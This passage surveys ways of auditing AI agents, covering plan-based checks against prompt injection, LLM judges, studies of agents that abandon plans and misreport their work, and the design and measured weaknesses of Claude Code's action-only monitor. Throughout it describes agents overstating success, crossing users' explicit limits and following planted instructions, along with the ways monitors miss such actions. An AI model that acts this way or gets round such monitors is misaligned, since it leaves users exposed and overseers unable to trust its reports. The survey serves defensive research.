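On the 76 tasks that Shavit held out for testing, 45.7% of attacks succeeded against the original agent. With the full audit, this fell to 3.3%, counting an attack as stopped if the audit flagged its first malicious call. The table instead uses the first malicious call that does more than look up the user's own data, because that is where the damage occurs. Flagged tasks include blocked ones.

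| Version of the audit | Attacks that still succeed | Harmless tasks flagged | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | – |
| Permitted tools only | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| All four checks | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Tools and arguments, own-data lookups exempt | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |
| All four checks, own-data lookups exempt | 2.0% | 31.6% | 23.2% |

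The simple list of permitted tools provides most of the protection. The rules about order have the worst trade-off, since the full audit stops about two percentage points more attacks than the version without them but blocks nearly twice as many harmless tasks. On the development tasks, unmet order rules caused 26 of the 35 false alarms. Agents often do things in an unexpected order for harmless reasons, and they probably do so even when following plans they wrote themselves.

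Many of the other mistakes came from gaps in the graph. The average graph permitted about four of the 11 to 28 available tools, and in 15% of harmless runs the agent needed a tool that the model had left out. Making the later checks more precise can't fix these omissions.

Exempting lookups of the user's own data doesn't increase successful attacks in the table, because reading does no harm until the agent writes or sends something. This result depends on someone sorting the tools correctly. Shavit sorted 69 of them by hand and kept the tool for fetching web pages under audit, since a web address can carry data out. When he also exempted that tool in the full audit, successful attacks rose from 2.0% to 5.8%.

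Shavit also had a reasoning model, GPT-5.2, review the flagged calls. The model received the request, the graph and the earlier calls but no tool results, so text planted in a document couldn't reach it directly. With tool and argument checks and the exemption for lookups in place, it cleared 7 of 28 harmless calls and none of 226 harmful ones. The share of harmless tasks flagged fell from 27.6% to 21.1%, which is still a lot of interruptions (these figures come from one of the three graphs per task that the table averages).

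These results may not hold in a live system. Shavit replayed old logs, and so had to assume that an agent gives up when the audit stops a call. A real agent might find another way to reach the attacker's goal or to finish a harmless task. The logs also came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In a small live trial, GPT-5.2 followed the planted instruction in none of 20 runs, so the audit had nothing to prevent. A much simpler defence, in which a model picks the relevant tools before the agent starts, let 6.5% of attacks through without reducing the number of completed tasks, and Shavit doesn't claim that the audit beats it.

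The audit also cannot identify who is making a request. In a simulation where a different person took over mid-session, its verdicts were no better than guessing, because each new request produced a new graph that permitted it.

### Asking a model to judge the match

Fixed rules work best when each step leaves a recognisable trace. A step such as "Check that they arrived" could mean listing a folder, searching it or opening a file. A language model can accept any of these without a separate rule for each, but it may also accept actions that don't match the step. Jia and colleagues cite AgentRewardBench, a study of web agents in which rule-based checks underestimated how often agents succeeded and model judges overestimated it.

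The Goal-Plan-Action framework gives each judge a narrow job. One judge assesses whether the plan is good, and another checks whether the agent followed it. Others assess the choice of tools, how the agent called them, the logic of the run and its efficiency. All the judges were the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, with different instructions.

The main test used 59 runs by a research agent, in which human experts had marked 281 errors. Together, the six judges found 267 of them (95%). A single judge looking for every kind of error found 151, or 154 when it also had a description of how the agent worked. The six judges also correctly located 241 errors in the log, while the single judge located at most 138. Much of the difference was in low-impact errors, of which the six judges found 81% and the single judge found less than 30%.

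Some of this advantage is unsurprising, because six judges have six chances to notice an error, and also six chances to raise a false alarm. The 95% also depends on how strictly judges' comments are matched to the marked errors. People did the matching in the main test. When Jia and colleagues used an automated grader instead, the tool-call judge's recall fell from 96.9% to 78.6% with the same instructions. Narrow questions still seem likely to help, given the size of the advantage, but 95% is probably generous.

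#### The plan-adherence judge

The judge that compares the plan with the actions gets the entire run. It must find the sections labelled as plans and treat the first as the original and any later ones as revisions. If no sections are labelled as plans, it may take the plan from the agent's thinking or a to-do list. It must not fill gaps in the plan by looking at what the agent did, and if it can't find a plan, it must report that. It then goes through the actions up to each revision, notes every deviation and cites the log record where each one occurred.

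The score goes from 0 to 3. A 3 requires the agent to have completed every step as planned, unless it gave an explicit reason for skipping, reordering or changing one. A run gets a 0 if the agent omitted, reordered or replaced several steps without explanation. Jia and colleagues deliberately left the middle scores loosely defined. The invoice run could reasonably get a 0 or a 1.

In one example from the judge's instructions, the plan's first step was to find a climate report using a search agent. Instead of searching, the agent being judged tried to open a file under a name it had made up. In the terms used earlier, this is a wrong tool. Under the same instructions, omitting a planned step always counts against the agent, even if the omission doesn't make the final answer worse.

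Of the 281 errors, 65 involved a failure to follow the plan. The judge caught 89% of these, but only 52% of its flags matched an error that the experts had marked. Jia and colleagues argue that the 52% is too low because the judge also found some real errors that the experts had missed. That would help explain why the judge's scores agree better with people's than its flags do. When a person scored the same runs, the judge gave the same score in 86% of cases, with scores of 1 and 2 merged. These results make its flags more suitable for human review than for stopping an agent automatically.

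A model can give different answers to the same question, so Jia and colleagues had each judge score the same runs five times. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The plan-adherence judge reached 0.83. This is good, but a run near a threshold could still pass one day and fail the next, which doesn't happen with a fixed rule. High agreement also doesn't show that the judge is accurate, since a judge can repeat the same mistake five times.

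Giving credit for explained deviations is a weakness if the agent may be trying to mislead, because the explanation is also just the agent's claim. An auditor could accept a reason only if there is evidence for it in the log, such as the error message the agent claims to have received.

Jia and colleagues dropped the plan judges for the two collections of runs without a visible plan and kept the judges for logic and efficiency. They also kept the tool-call judge for a coding agent that did nearly everything through a single Python tool. The remaining judges can find a badly formed command or a pointless repetition, but not a departure from a plan.

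### When the agent follows a bad plan

None of these methods can detect that the plan itself was wrong. If the agent in the invoice example had declared in its plan that it would delete notes.txt, even the plan-adherence judge would have had no reason to lower the score for the deletion.

Following a poor plan can also be worse than having none. Liu and colleagues gave coding agents altered versions of the standard plan, with phases removed, added or moved, and found that a bad plan harmed their results more than no plan at all. Even adding sensible-looking phases early on could make agents less successful if they didn't suit the way the model normally worked. With the standard plan, on the other hand, agents that kept to it more closely repaired more bugs. A high adherence score is therefore good news only if someone has reason to trust the plan. (How often agents stick to their plans at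 all is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

Jia and colleagues instruct their judge for plan quality to ignore what the agent did after planning, except to understand why it revised its plan. This prevents a lucky outcome from making a bad plan look good. The judge is the weakest of their six. It found 71% of the plan errors, and only 37% of its flags matched an error that the experts had marked, though these figures are rough because the test had only 14 plan errors. Its agreement between repeated runs was 0.63, the lowest of the six, but automatically rewriting its instructions raised this to 0.81.

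A good plan in this sense achieves the user's goal efficiently with the available tools, so the judge might not object to a plan to delete the failing tests. To catch such a plan, an auditor can derive limits from the user's request, as Shavit does. The contracts covered later with staged monitors also set limits derived from the user's task.

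## How often agents depart from their plans and misreport their work

Agents doing ordinary work without instructions to misbehave routinely depart from their plans and report little of what they did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured both in SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. In the typical session with a recoverable plan, a third of the planned steps did not appear in the log in the planned order. In their final reports, agents mentioned an average of 9.4% of the actions they took. Both figures are easy to misread because they depend heavily on how the researchers converted written plans and reports into items a program could count.

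### Multi-step plans

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced each plan and each log to a sequence of six action types, such as reading, writing and executing. They then calculated a divergence score:

divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / number of planned steps

LCS (longest common subsequence) is here the largest number of planned steps that appear in the log in the planned order, even if other actions come between them. Suppose an agent plans to run the tests (execute), edit auth.ts (write) and run the tests again (execute). It runs the tests, reads a file, makes the edit and stops. Two of the three planned steps appear in order, so the divergence is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

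That is the median across the 2,646 sessions that had both a plan and a log. The mean was 0.357, and values ranged from 0, where every step appeared in order, to 1, where none did. On average, agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps altogether.

The score misses some departures. An edit to the wrong file still counts as the planned write, and since a typical log had 59 actions for six planned steps, some steps probably matched an action by coincidence. Other parts of the method overstate divergence. The researchers pooled everything an agent had planned during a session, so a step that the agent sensibly replaced in a revised plan still counts as missing. The model that extracted the plans also made up some steps. The researchers checked 171 extracted steps by hand and judged that the agent had never stated 33 of them. The one-third figure is therefore rough, and it applies only to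 sessions in which the model found a plan, which were fewer than half.

Divergence also had no measurable association with whether developers later changed or removed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, where 1 means no association; 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). This fits the earlier point that agents often have good reasons to change course. But later edits are a crude sign of trouble and would not reveal, for example, that an agent had deleted a customer's data.

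The best evidence on departures from users' instructions comes from developers' complaints. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a model to search 20,574 sessions, including many from SWE-chat, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 38.3% of these episodes, the agent had violated an explicit constraint, and in 10.2% it had gone beyond the request. These are shares of complaints, not of sessions, and they leave out everything the developer missed or silently fixed. Only 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse, but in most of those the agent had crossed an explicit limit on its authority.

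### The next action

Agents' next actions rarely contradict a decision they state in an explicit tag, but a careless measurement can make the same agents look very inconsistent. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* found this with language models playing poker. At each turn, a model reasoned about its hand and then chose to fold, check, call or raise.

One measure of consistency searched the models' reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call", treated the last match as the decision, and compared it with the actual move. By this method, Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted itself in 26.4% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 22.0%. The other method took the decision from a line beginning with "DECISION:", which the models were told to write before moving. The contradiction rates then fell to 0.7% and 1.8%, and a third model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, had a rate of 1.4%.

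The phrase search failed because a player who reasons properly considers several moves. If a model wrote that it could call but that raising was stronger, its response mentioned both moves, and the search often picked the rejected one. The search also found no decision in about half of Haiku's responses and a quarter of Flash-Lite's.

When a behaviour is rare, even a moderately inaccurate parser can greatly overstate how often it occurs. Suppose agents contradict themselves in 2% of cases, and a parser catches 90% of the contradictions but also flags 20% of the consistent cases. The measured contradiction rate would be 0.9 × 2% + 0.2 × 98%, or 21.4%, nearly all of it from false positives.

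The low rates from the tag provide little evidence about plans made twenty actions earlier. The model writes the tag immediately before its move, in the same response, so it has little opportunity to learn something new or lose track. Another limit is that DeepSeek-Reasoner produced a readable tag in only 62% of its responses.

#### From reasoning to decision

The models were less reliable at the earlier step of turning their reasoning into a decision. In a separate test, Haiku had to write down its estimated chance of winning, the minimum chance that would justify staying in, the rule for choosing a move, and its decision. In one hand, it estimated a 42% chance of winning and needed only 16.7%. Its rule was to raise if its estimate exceeded the minimum by more than five percentage points. The rule therefore called for a raise, but Haiku announced a call because the hand seemed marginal,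 and then called.

Haiku misapplied its own rule in this way in 218 of 1,928 decisions (11.3%), even though its estimates were reasonable. All but one of these errors were too cautious. In a follow-up test, an instruction to apply the rule mechanically, without reconsidering the hand, cut the rate from 13.9% to 6.8%. DeepSeek-Reasoner made the same error in only 3.1% of decisions.

A checker that compares the tagged decision with the action would pass all of these cases because the two matched, even though Haiku's decision didn't follow from its reasons.

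#### Phone agents

Studies of agents that operate smartphones report larger gaps, although here too the method of measurement is part of the problem. *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used three collections of phone tasks, with a known correct action for each step, to distinguish two kinds of mismatch. In an execution gap, the agent's reasoning points to the correct action but the agent does something else. In a reasoning gap, the agent takes the correct action although its reasoning points to a different one.

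Across six models, execution gaps occurred in 2.3% to 21.8% of steps and reasoning gaps in 2.1% to 10.6%. Execution gaps were more common in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and task collection. Neither rate includes steps where the reasoning and the action were both wrong but in different ways, so the total mismatch could be higher.

Dong and colleagues gave the agent's reasoning and the screenshot to another model, which identified the action the reasoning pointed to. They discarded the cases on which two human annotators disagreed or could not decide. In the remaining cases, this evaluator matched the human labels 77% to 94% of the time, depending on the agent and the tasks. The largest execution gap, 21.8%, came from an agent and a set of tasks on which the evaluator was wrong 21.1% of the time. Because the evaluator could see the screen, it may sometimes have inferred the correct action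 from the screenshot when the agent's reasoning was vague.

Some of the mismatches are less serious than they sound. In the paper's example of a reasoning gap, the agent wrote that it would click the back button in the corner of the screen, but pressed the phone's back key instead. An execution gap may be a badly aimed tap.

Larger versions of one agent had smaller gaps, but Dong and colleagues put the execution gap above 10% even for the largest, which has 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Their appendix, however, gives only about 9% for a version a tenth of that size on the same tasks, which is hard to reconcile with that trend. These agents probably do have a gap between reasoning and action, but its size is uncertain.

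### What reports leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' final reports with their action logs in 5,115 sessions. They split each report into separate claims and matched each claim to at most one logged action. The reports covered an average of 9.4% of logged actions, which leaves an average omission rate (the share of actions with no matching claim) of 90.6%.

Much of this results from the method. A typical report contained four claims and a typical log contained 59 actions, so even if each claim matched a different action, the report would cover only about 7% of the actions. An agent that ran the tests six times and reported "I ran the tests" would get credit for one run.

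Leaving things out of a report isn't in itself deceit, since a report that listed every file the agent opened would be nearly as long as the log, and nobody would read it. An omission misleads when the missing fact would change what the reader does next, as with a failed repair attempt or an undeclared deletion. Counting the logged actions missing from a report doesn't distinguish these from routine file reads. The omission rate was also only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where developers later changed the agent's code, so a high rate is nearly useless as a warning sign.

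#### Missing information that matters

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a better test by checking whether a reader could answer questions about the work from the agent's reports. Agents worked on 37 software repairs in four stages: investigate, fix, test, and assess the remaining risk. After each stage, a model used the full record of the run to write questions about what had happened, and a second copy of the model tried to answer them from different material.

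| What the reader had | Score on the questions |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports and the user's instructions | 52.0% |
| Everything displayed in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |

The gap remained for 30 repairs that passed tests the agent had never seen, where the final scores were 57.1% from the reports and 91.9% from the full record. It also remained for questions that two different models considered relevant to a supervisor's decisions, with scores of 55.3% and 91.4%. In one run, the agent discovered that for certain kinds of user account, changing a password could cause a server error when the person next used another device. A supervisor would want to know this before releasing the code, but the agent's reports did not convey it.

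Two human annotators independently judged that more than half of the missing information (55% and 59%) concerned subjects the agent had mentioned without giving enough detail. Adding only a brief mention of the missing fact to a report didn't help the reader. Adding the evidence raised the score by 19 points compared with a brief mention, though the researchers had chosen that evidence knowing the answer. In a fairer test, a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at about the same length, and scores rose by about eight points, so agents could report better without writing more.

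The agents themselves scored 93.6% when the researchers put the same questions to a copy of the session. This suggests that auditors could, with little extra effort, ask the agent afterwards what failed, what it worked around and what it left unchecked. The answers are still declarations that need checking, and a real supervisor wouldn't have questions written by someone who had already read the record. Models also answered all the questions in this study, so the scores are only a guide to what people would miss.

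#### Do reports follow the plan instead of the log?

An agent that abandons its plan might still describe its work as if it had followed the plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for this by measuring how much of a report's sequence of actions also appeared in the plan, and subtracting how much appeared in the log. A positive result means the report resembles the plan more than the log. The median was exactly zero, but the result tended to rise as agents diverged further from their plans (a correlation of 0.55). They conclude that reports drift back toward the plan when agents depart from it.

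Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. If every planned step appears in the log in order, the report shares with the log everything it shares with the plan, so the result can't be positive. This limit loosens as the log diverges from the plan. The researchers' adjustment for the lengths of the plan, log and report doesn't remove it. The drift may well be real, since an agent often still has the plan in its context when it writes its final message, but the correlation overstates the evidence for it.

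### What reports get wrong

False claims are more serious than omissions and harder to count. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to judge whether the log supported each claim that their matching rules couldn't resolve. They then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 67% of these claims, while the human reader accepted 36%. Agreement was only slightly better than chance (kappa 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so they reported the resulting rate of unsupported claims, 35.3%, but drew no conclusions from it.

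In one claim that failed the hand check, an agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files and never run them. In another, an agent reported that it had created a pull request (a proposal to merge code into a project), but the log showed only commands that inspected existing work.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) instead relied on human annotation. They sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat. One author compared each report with the record of the work, and another verified the labels. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record established, so an unfaithful claim is not necessarily a lie and may even be true. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.2%), and two or more in 100.

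In a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then conceded were wrong or unsupported, 69% overstated the agent's success. Often the agent had done some real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the code and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository. Another announced that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version. An auditor who looked only for a push or a health check in the log would have approved both reports. In the other claims, agents misreported a number or a check, credited work to the wrong file or version, or gave a faulty technical explanation. The set includes only errors that users noticed, so subtler kinds may be underrepresented.

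Sorting out such a claim took an average of 4.3 more user messages and about 13 minutes of recorded agent and tool time. The medians were three messages and under six minutes.

False reports may also make up a growing share of agents' problems. Tang and colleagues classified 22.6% of developers' complaints as inaccurate self-reporting, and this share grew between February 2025 and April 2026 while the overall rate of complaints fell. However, the growth was not statistically significant within either editor-based or command-line sessions alone. Some of the increase may reflect a shift toward command-line sessions, which had more of these complaints.

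Benchmarks can check a claim of success against the state of the software. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) did this for AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. Agents that explicitly announce when they have finished had claimed success in 75.8% of their failures, so most of these failures looked like successes to anyone who read only the final message. The figure excludes tasks the agents completed, so it is not the share of all their reports that were false.

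### Catching false claims automatically

Yang, He and colleagues also built a checker called FaithDetector. It identifies the checkable claims in a report, compares each with the record of the work, and returns a verdict with the evidence. Its instructions cover the kinds of error found in the challenged claims. They compared FaithDetector with a simple request to the same model, GPT-6 Astra, on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. Both had access to the same records.

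| Method | Recall | Share of flags that were correct | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" | 59.7% | 78.8% | 4.2% |
| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 90.9% | 2.2% |

With the simple request, a very capable model missed two in five unfaithful claims even though it had the entire record. The comparison doesn't show which part of FaithDetector improved detection. Checking claims one at a time may have helped more than the list of error types, much as narrow questions helped the plan and tool judges described earlier.

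These results are probably optimistic. The same researchers wrote the checker's instructions and the labels, using SWE-chat sessions for both. The test also left out claims that the annotators couldn't resolve, including those with missing evidence, which are the ones an auditor would have trouble with in practice.

FaithDetector can also be too strict. In one case, an agent reported that installing some packages had created a file listing their exact versions. The file had not existed before, the installation succeeded, and the command normally creates that file. FaithDetector still flagged the claim because the agent had not looked at the file afterwards. Requiring that check might be reasonable for a bank's payment system, but it would be tiresome for most software projects.

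Other AI judges err in the opposite direction. Advani found that judges on AppWorld treated longer and more complex sequences of actions as evidence of success, even when an agent had only read data and changed nothing. An auditor therefore needs to know which way a judge tends to err before using its flags.

### Using declarations without measuring the parser

For a single risky action, an auditor can have the agent state its decision in a fixed format immediately before the call. Ordinary code can then compare the stated decision with the call, and mismatches are rare enough to deserve attention. A match doesn't show that the decision was sound or that the user authorised it.

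An auditor can use a multi-step plan to find planned steps with no matching action in the log, as well as logged actions that the plan doesn't include. But the overall divergence score is weak evidence of whether the work was good.

An auditor can best treat a final report as a list of claims to verify, starting with the ones that determine whether someone will merge, deploy or pay for the work. For a claim about an outcome, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend finding the action that verified it. If the claim is "all tests pass", that action is a test run after the last edit. The auditor must also confirm that the evidence applies to the right version and conditions. Yang, He and colleagues describe an agent that tested a plugin with a simulated client and then assured the user that the plugin would start normally. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt. They suggest that the agent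 should have reported the simulated test and added that startup in the real program "remains to be checked".

Before trusting a mismatch rate, the auditor should have a person label a random sample of cases without seeing the program's verdicts. The sample should include cases the program did not flag, so that the auditor can find mismatches it missed. The auditor should separately count cases the program couldn't read, since treating them as matches or mismatches would distort the rate. If the program wrongly flags consistent cases at about the same rate as the total mismatch rate it reports, as the phrase search in the poker study nearly did, the reported rate measures the program's errors rather than the agent's behavior.

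## Monitors that see only the actions

An action-only monitor never reads an agent's declarations, so it doesn't have to interpret them. The main argument for this design is that an agent's explanation can lead a monitor to approve something it would otherwise block. Anthropic gives the example of an agent claiming that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier. This can happen even when the agent isn't being deceptive, because an agent making an honest mistake will produce the same kind of explanation.

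The monitor in Claude Code's auto mode is the best documented example of this approach. According to Anthropic's engineering post of March 2026, the software removes the agent's messages, the results of its tool calls, and the short descriptions it attaches to its commands, so the monitor sees only the user's messages and the executable part of each call.

The software removes tool results from the monitor's input because planted instructions usually arrive in them. Suppose an agent reads a file containing an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address, and then tries to do so. The monitor hasn't read the file, but it can still block the call because the user never asked the agent to send passwords anywhere. The agent has to read the file, so a separate program scans tool results first and adds a warning if one seems to contain an attempt to take over the agent.

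### Which calls the monitor checks

Most calls skip the monitor. In the March design, the software immediately allowed tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and search, and anything the user had chosen to always allow. It also let the agent create and edit files inside the project folder, because the user can review and reverse those changes with version control (software that keeps earlier versions of files). The monitor checked everything else, including shell commands, web requests and file operations outside the project.

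The user's own permission rules could undermine this arrangement. Someone tired of permission requests may have allowed every Python command, and a Python command can do almost anything. Auto mode therefore suspends such broad rules but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. Anthropic concedes that its list of rules to suspend will never be complete. According to its current documentation, edits to certain protected files now go to the monitor even if the user has a rule allowing them.

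### A fast filter and a slower second look

The monitor first answers yes or no, without reasoning. It is instructed to block when in doubt. If it lets the call through, the call runs immediately. If it flags the call, the same model gets the same input again, except that the final instruction now asks it to reason carefully before deciding. The model can reuse most of its earlier processing, so the second check takes less computation.

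The monitor has to judge a command by what it would do, even if it looks harmless. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the monitor should evaluate the script's contents, which addresses the "bash cleanup.sh" problem described earlier. The monitor treats several commands joined together as one action.

It then checks whether the action matches a blocking rule, whether an exception applies, and whether the user authorised it. In March, the default set had more than twenty blocking rules against actions such as irreversible deletion, sending internal data outside, turning off logs and skipping review on shared systems. One of the few exceptions let the agent install packages that the project already listed as requirements. Organisations can change the rules and name the servers and storage they trust. By default, the March version trusted only the project's own repository.

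### What counts as authorisation

Under Anthropic's basic rule, anything the agent chose for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one incident at the company, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user hadn't identified that job, which could have belonged to someone else.

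A user who permits a risky action has to name what makes it risky. Permission normally covers one action, so Anthropic requires a second permission for a second force-push unless the user has given a standing one. The monitor rereads the user's messages at each check to find permissions and prohibitions, so it can no longer find a prohibition if a summary of the conversation leaves it out. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything the user needs to guarantee.

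The user's wording strongly affects what the monitor allows. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, found that auto mode allowed every call tested when the user's own message contained the instruction to make it. This is largely by design, but it leaves little protection against a user's careless request. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company designed the monitor never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request. A user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

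### Sub-agents and blocked actions

Auto mode checks a sub-agent's task before the sub-agent starts, because once it starts, the orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message and would look like authorisation. If the monitor rejects the task, the sub-agent doesn't start. Otherwise, auto mode applies the usual checks to each action the sub-agent takes.

At the end, the monitor reviews the sub-agent's whole history, because something the sub-agent read may have taken control of it midway. If the monitor objects, the software still delivers the sub-agent's report to the orchestrator, with a security warning at the top. This last check is weaker than the first because it can't undo what the sub-agent did and relies on the orchestrator to heed the warning.

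When the monitor blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the block. Anthropic reports that the agent usually finds one, so a false alarm typically leads to a single retry. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and asks the user.

If no user was available, the March version ended the run at that point. The current version blocks the action and lets the agent continue. This prevents a few false alarms from ending an overnight job, but it also lets an unattended agent keep attempting forbidden actions.

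### The results and their uncertainty

Anthropic tested the monitor on tool calls by its own employees, on real overeager actions, and on synthetic attempts to leak data.

| Test set | Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

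The second stage reviews only the calls that the first has flagged, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch anything the first stage missed. On the real calls, it cleared about 810 of 850 false alarms. It also wrongly cleared about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught, and one in 25 of the data leaks.

Without the second stage, auto mode would be hard to use. In a run of 100 calls like those in the test, the fast filter alone would wrongly block eight or nine. With both stages, if errors are independent, about two thirds of such runs would have no false alarms. Anthropic doesn't state whether the 10,000 calls include those that skip the monitor. If they do, the false positive rate among the calls the monitor evaluates is higher than 0.4%.

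The 17% miss rate is much less certain than the false positive rate. It corresponds to about nine of 52 actions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The set is small because it includes only dangerous actions that agents attempted in real sessions and that somebody noticed. Employees had refused some of these actions, and others were discovered afterwards. The monitor may be worse at catching actions that nobody noticed. The fast filter's 6.6% is probably optimistic because Anthropic tuned the filter on this same set. That figure also doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs.

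All these figures come from the developer, about its own product and mostly its own staff. Anthropic does call the 17% "the honest number", and considers auto mode an improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully review every action. (Its later comparison with 1,053 human testers suggests that careful review is uncommon.)

### Whether less information helps

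Anthropic also tested the monitor with other inputs. When it added the agent's messages and tool results, the monitor did worse on the overeager actions. When it removed the user's messages and left only the tool calls, the monitor missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly requested. Anthropic therefore kept the user's messages and the tool calls. It suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less chance to influence the verdict.

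This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because Anthropic gives no figures for the comparison, and with a test set this small, a difference of a few actions could be chance. Anthropic also added the agent's messages and the tool results together, so the result doesn't show which of them made performance worse. If the tool results were mainly responsible, the case for withholding the agent's reasoning would be weaker.

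Outside research gives some support to showing monitors only an agent's actions. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* found that monitors often did better with less information about an agent's reasoning and actions. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), researchers changed the reasoning in 800 web-agent runs but not the actions, and model judges then accepted more failed tasks as successes. Those judges were assessing task completion, though, and a safety monitor may react differently.

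The monitor's capability also seems to matter. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) identified rule-breaking answers that a small judge flagged when it read only the answer but accepted when it could also read the reasoning. With a more capable judge, this reversal happened in at most two of 60 cases. Withholding the reasoning may therefore help weaker monitors more than stronger ones.

Hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitor probably also helps most when the action looks bad on its own. *CoT Red-Handed* found that reasoning misled monitors when sabotage was obvious but helped them in cases that action-only monitors couldn't reliably catch. The next section covers those gains.

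Anthropic removes tool results from the monitor's input to keep planted instructions away from it. The benefit is hard to test with Anthropic's current models because so few attacks succeed even without the monitor. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to try 72 scenarios with planted instructions, ten times each. According to Anthropic, none of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. With auto mode off, only 0.09% succeeded on average against its latest models.

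### Accepting weak evidence of consent

When Anthropic launched auto mode, it warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the monitor might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous or if the monitor lacked information about the user's environment. Independent researchers have since found serious problems in both cases.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to the action. In one example, it took a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) as permission for a force-push. In another, it took a user's approval of an earlier, similar action as approval for the new one. Anthropic tried changing the monitor's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. That isn't very surprising, because a monitor strict enough to reject "clean up the PR" would also interrupt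 users who did mean the force-push.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on requests of this kind. They wrote 128 requests for maintaining software systems that gave a clear goal but left the exact target, the reach of the action or its risk unclear. Agents given these requests took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared auto mode's decision on each with their own label. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

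Part of the reason was that 36.8% of the actions were file edits inside the project, which skip the monitor. But even among the 160 actions the monitor did judge, it flagged only 29.7% of the unauthorised ones, compared with 31.9% of the authorised ones. On these requests, a flag gave practically no information about whether the user had authorised the action, and a stricter or looser threshold would be unlikely to fix that.

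Ji and colleagues don't regard this as contradicting Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests, while Anthropic used actions from ordinary work. The labels are also debatable, since reasonable people can disagree about how much a vague request allows. An organisation whose staff give agents short, loose instructions should still expect a miss rate above 17%.

### What the commands leave out

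A monitor that reads only commands has no record of where the agent got the values in them. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the agent may have found it in a list of search results or made it up. The search results would show which, but the monitor doesn't receive them. Anthropic accepts this loss of information in order to keep planted text away from the monitor.

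An action-only monitor also can't see the agent's motive. If an agent copies a customer list to another folder to prepare a leak, and only its reasoning shows that intent, the monitor will probably allow the copy. For this reason, Anthropic regards monitoring the reasoning as a complement to monitoring actions.

Sometimes a command doesn't reveal what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", a common command for deleting old build files and building a program again. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, so it can remove only the old build files in one project and the source code and its history in another.

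To measure this problem, they created 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a harmless twin with the same request and command. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the monitor blocked 3.9% of the harmless twins. In a similar case, the user asked the agent to run "make migrate" to update a database. Auto mode allowed the command, which also deleted three tables.

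Wu and colleagues propose running each command first in an isolated container with no network access and recording its effects. A second model then decides whether the user's task covers those effects. If it doesn't, the software restores the files and tells the agent why. When the researchers used this system, Caper, in place of the monitor in Claude Code, the share of dangerous tasks ending in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, and the share of their harmless counterparts that were blocked fell to 2.0%. The improvement was smaller on SABER, a broader set of 682 tasks, where harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

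The researchers ran auto mode's monitor on an OpenAI model, with an agent from another developer, so these numbers don't measure auto mode as Anthropic ships it. They were also comparing it with their own invention, Caper. But a better model wouldn't fix the basic problem, because a monitor can't tell two cases apart when the text it sees is identical in both. Caper also has limits. For example, it can't take back an email, so it has to keep such effects inside the container while it decides.

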